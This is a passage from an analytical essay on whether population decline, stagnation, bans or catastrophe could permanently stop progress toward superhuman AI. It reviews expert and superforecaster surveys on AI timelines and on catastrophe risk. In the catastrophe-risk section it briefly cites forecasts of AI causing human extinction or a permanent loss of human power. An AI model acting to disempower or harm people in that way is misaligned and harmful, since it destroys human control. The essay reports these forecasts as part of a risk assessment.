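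$$A_{\max} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta g_0}{\lambda \eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the population falls by 1 per cent a year. If technology initially grows by 2 per cent a year and $\beta$ is 3, roughly the value Jones and three colleagues have estimated for the whole American economy, technology never reaches twice its present level. For chips, which improved by about 35 per cent a year with a $\beta$ of about 0.2, the same fall in population gives a ceiling of roughly 33,000 times the starting level.

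A falling population would count against the claim that only a physical catastrophe could stop progress if it kept machines below human level. The decline would result from billions of people's choices about their own families, not from a physical disaster or a decision about AI. But the calculation that it would stop progress assumes that people do all the research, and machines that could do some of it would make up for missing scientists. The decline would also have to come soon, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would keep growing until the 2080s.

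A shrinking population need not shrink forever. Suppose 99 per cent of people belong to groups that shrink by 1 per cent a year, and the other 1 per cent belong to a group that grows by 1 per cent a year. The total falls to about a fifth of its starting size after 230 years, then rises again. This assumes that children have families as large as their parents did, which they often don't. If they do, the decline delays progress for a long time but doesn't stop it permanently.

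Lasting economic stagnation might also stop progress. According to Bella Caledonia, MacAskill argues that people in a stagnant world would have less economic reason to pursue science and critical thinking, so values that favour hierarchy and conformity would spread. Stagnation might then sustain itself. He mentions a hypothesis that the Islamic Golden Age ended because political elites used an anti-scientific religious ideology to entrench their power. But science went on to flourish elsewhere. To stop progress permanently, stagnation would have to take hold in every country that could develop AI and never end in any of them.

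In his 2007 talk, Vinge described a pleasant version of such a future, "The Golden Age", in which population declines peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and people live for many thousands of years without a Singularity. He still thought it reasonable to expect that "at some point the species would become something greater", perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years.

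## What forecasts say about both claims

Several organisations have asked AI researchers and skilled forecasters when machines will surpass people and how likely a global catastrophe is. The answers are guesses about unprecedented events, so they cannot settle either claim. They do show how much informed people doubt each premise, as long as the question asked matches that premise.

### Every task and every occupation

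In four surveys since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is the question that most closely matches the possibility claim. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, not what people would adopt.

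The cost condition makes this definition stricter than the possibility claim, because a machine that beat everyone but cost more than the workers would not count. The definition is looser in other ways, because a different machine could do each task and "human workers" need not mean the best worker in the world.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the researchers' combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

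AI Impacts contacted nearly 20,000 researchers, of whom about 10 per cent replied and 1,580 remained in the analysis. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts looked for respondents. The answers also predate the results of 2026. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply to the 2023 survey and expected such machines earlier, so a more representative sample might have given an earlier date. It still advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

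The date depends heavily on the wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, when all *occupations* would be fully automatable. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for all tasks. The two dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

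*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The need for deployment would not explain the later date in the AI Impacts survey, which asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

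One likely reason is that the question about occupations made people think of hard cases. Before answering it, they considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and named one that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone asked about "every task" may think of ordinary tasks and forget the hard ones. If so, 2098 better reflects these researchers' view of "every", and 2042 is closer to their view of "nearly every".

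### What the survey leaves out

AI Impacts told respondents to its 2023 survey to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, so *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that survey, introduces its main forecast with the words "if science continues undisrupted". AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year, so the dates in the latest results presumably depend on the same assumption.

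A large nuclear war would clearly break that assumption, so the survey excludes catastrophe and cannot test whether one would stop progress, or whether anything else would. It is less clear whether respondents also ignored bans. Some may have counted a worldwide ban on AI research as a major disruption to science and ignored it, while others may have allowed for one in their dates.

The way analysts combine the answers also hides any belief that such machines are impossible. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. AI Impacts has used the gamma distribution, whose curve always rises to 100 per cent eventually. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that such machines are impossible,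 and so gives probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 per cent for three successive dates. The curve treats the whole remaining 70 per cent as the chance that they arrive later.

Surveys that offer "never" as an answer are more useful here. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). About 4 per cent said the chance of this would never reach 50 per cent. About 16 per cent said it would never reach 90 per cent, which means they saw at least a 10 per cent chance that it would never happen.

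In October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that four of them (3.9 per cent) thought it impossible, 22.3 per cent thought it already existed, and 52.4 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Both surveys suggest that few researchers consider human-level AI impossible, though both define it as much less than surpassing humans in "every aspect" of intelligence.

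### A forecast without the condition

The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask its panel to assume that science would continue. In April and May 2026 it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out what the system has to do:

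- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90 per cent of their colleagues, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- It does so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It is commercially available, and running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The forecast milestone excludes plumbing and surgery, and machines could reach it while people were still better at one task in ten. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance that machines reach it this century. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. Including the 20 per cent chance that machines do not reach it this century moves the experts' 50 per cent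 date to the late 2050s.

The remaining 20 per cent covers every way the forecast could fail: a technical barrier, a delay past 2100, a catastrophe, a ban, or a panel that cannot agree on whether the system qualifies. Anyone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance must, to be consistent, give at least 80 per cent to each thing it requires. At least half of the experts are therefore committed to at least an 80 per cent chance that such a system is possible, and at most a 20 per cent chance that restraint, or anything else, prevents it until 2100.

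Strictly speaking, the panellists were predicting one another's opinions. A forecaster who expected her fellow panellists to be stubborn would give a lower number than her own belief in the technology would justify. This kind of question has caused confusion before. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the panel's first results in *Introducing LEAP*, then revised its account after readers found an error in how it had interpreted one of those results.

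The panel may also be underestimating the pace. The institute asked it to predict the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR, the group that makes these measurements, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Most of the progress predicted for eight months had appeared in under three weeks. This is only one measure, though, and it covers software, where progress has been unusually fast.

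### Vinge's window

The central forecasts all fall after 2030, the end of the window Vinge gave for the Singularity:

| What has to happen | Who answered | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|
| A machine passes a fixed set of tests | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Most panellists agree that general AI exists | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
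| Most panellists agree that general AI exists | Experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| All occupations are automatable | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Metaculus's tests include holding a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and assembling a complicated model car. A machine could pass all the tests and still be worse than people at many things, which helps explain the early date.

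The period Vinge predicted has not ended, and his prediction is easier to meet in one way, because enhanced people or a network of people and computers would also count. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 10 per cent chance of being able to do every task by 2027. These forecasts suggest that Vinge's date was probably too early, but researchers' predicted dates have moved 19 years closer to his since 2016.

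### How likely a catastrophe is

The most detailed forecasts of catastrophe come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts, who spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. In the tournament a *catastrophe* meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and *extinction* meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median chances by 2100 were:

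| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Neither definition matches a permanent stop to progress. Losing 10 per cent of today's population would mean more than 800 million deaths, but the survivors might keep most of the world's knowledge and industry. Extinction would certainly stop progress, but so would a smaller disaster that left survivors unable ever to rebuild. The chance of a permanent stop should therefore be between the figures for catastrophe and extinction. If Rodriguez is right about survival, and if recovery is not much harder, it is closer to the figure for extinction. The experts rated a nuclear catastrophe about 15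 times as likely as nuclear extinction, and the superforecasters about 54 times, so both groups evidently thought people would survive most nuclear catastrophes.

The figures for catastrophes caused by AI mostly do not belong in this calculation. A machine capable of exterminating humanity would probably have surpassed people in most respects already, so the extermination could hardly be said to have prevented such machines. The same applies to the latest AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

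A catastrophe can prevent machines that surpass humans only if it happens before such machines are built. If they arrive by mid-century, a war in 2090 would come too late, so only the part of the risk that falls before mid-century counts.

Forecasters also disagree enormously, which the medians don't show. Among the tournament's forecasters who gave AI-caused extinction a chance above zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

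Other surveys use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. In a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results if nobody took further precautions. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) gives the threshold for "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005 and did not noticeably slow computing, so such figures are not evidence about a permanent stop.

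### Putting the probabilities together

Machines that surpass people will exist only if they are possible, no catastrophe stops progress first, and people do not ban them for good. Suppose someone gives these conditions probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that such machines are eventually built is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77$$

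The numbers are illustrative, though a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that stops progress is compatible with the tournament's results. A person with these beliefs thinks machines will probably surpass people. But she should reject the claim that only a physical catastrophe could stop them, because she gives a lasting ban a one-in-ten chance of stopping progress when no catastrophe has done so.

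By her numbers, a ban is a more likely obstacle than a catastrophe. If the machines are possible, catastrophe stops them in 5 per cent of cases and a ban in $0.95 \times 0.10$, or 9.5 per cent, so catastrophe accounts for only about a third of the failures. For it to account for 95 per cent of them, the chance of a lasting ban would have to be below 0.3 per cent, which means raising her last figure from 0.90 to more than 0.997. If catastrophe were less likely than she estimates, reaching that share would require even more certainty that nothing else could stop progress.

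The reverse combination is also consistent. Someone who expects a terrible war might give the three conditions probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 1. That person fully accepts the only-catastrophe claim but sees only a 36 per cent chance that the machines will ever exist.

Besides a ban, permanent loss of funding, a shrinking population or lasting stagnation could stop progress without a physical catastrophe, so each needs its own factor in the probability calculation. If there were five such obstacles and each had a 2 per cent chance of stopping progress for good, the chance of getting past all of them would be $0.98^5$, or about 0.90. To raise that to 0.99, each obstacle's chance would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent. No forecast discussed here comes close to supporting that much confidence, particularly over an unlimited period.

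Obstacles to AI progress can also combine. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity might leave the chip industry able to recover but persuade the survivors to outlaw advanced AI. If the ban lasted, stopping progress would have required both the war and the ban. Counting this case as a catastrophe would make it easier to defend the claim that only a physical catastrophe could stop AI, but the claim would then cover catastrophes too small to stop progress by themselves.
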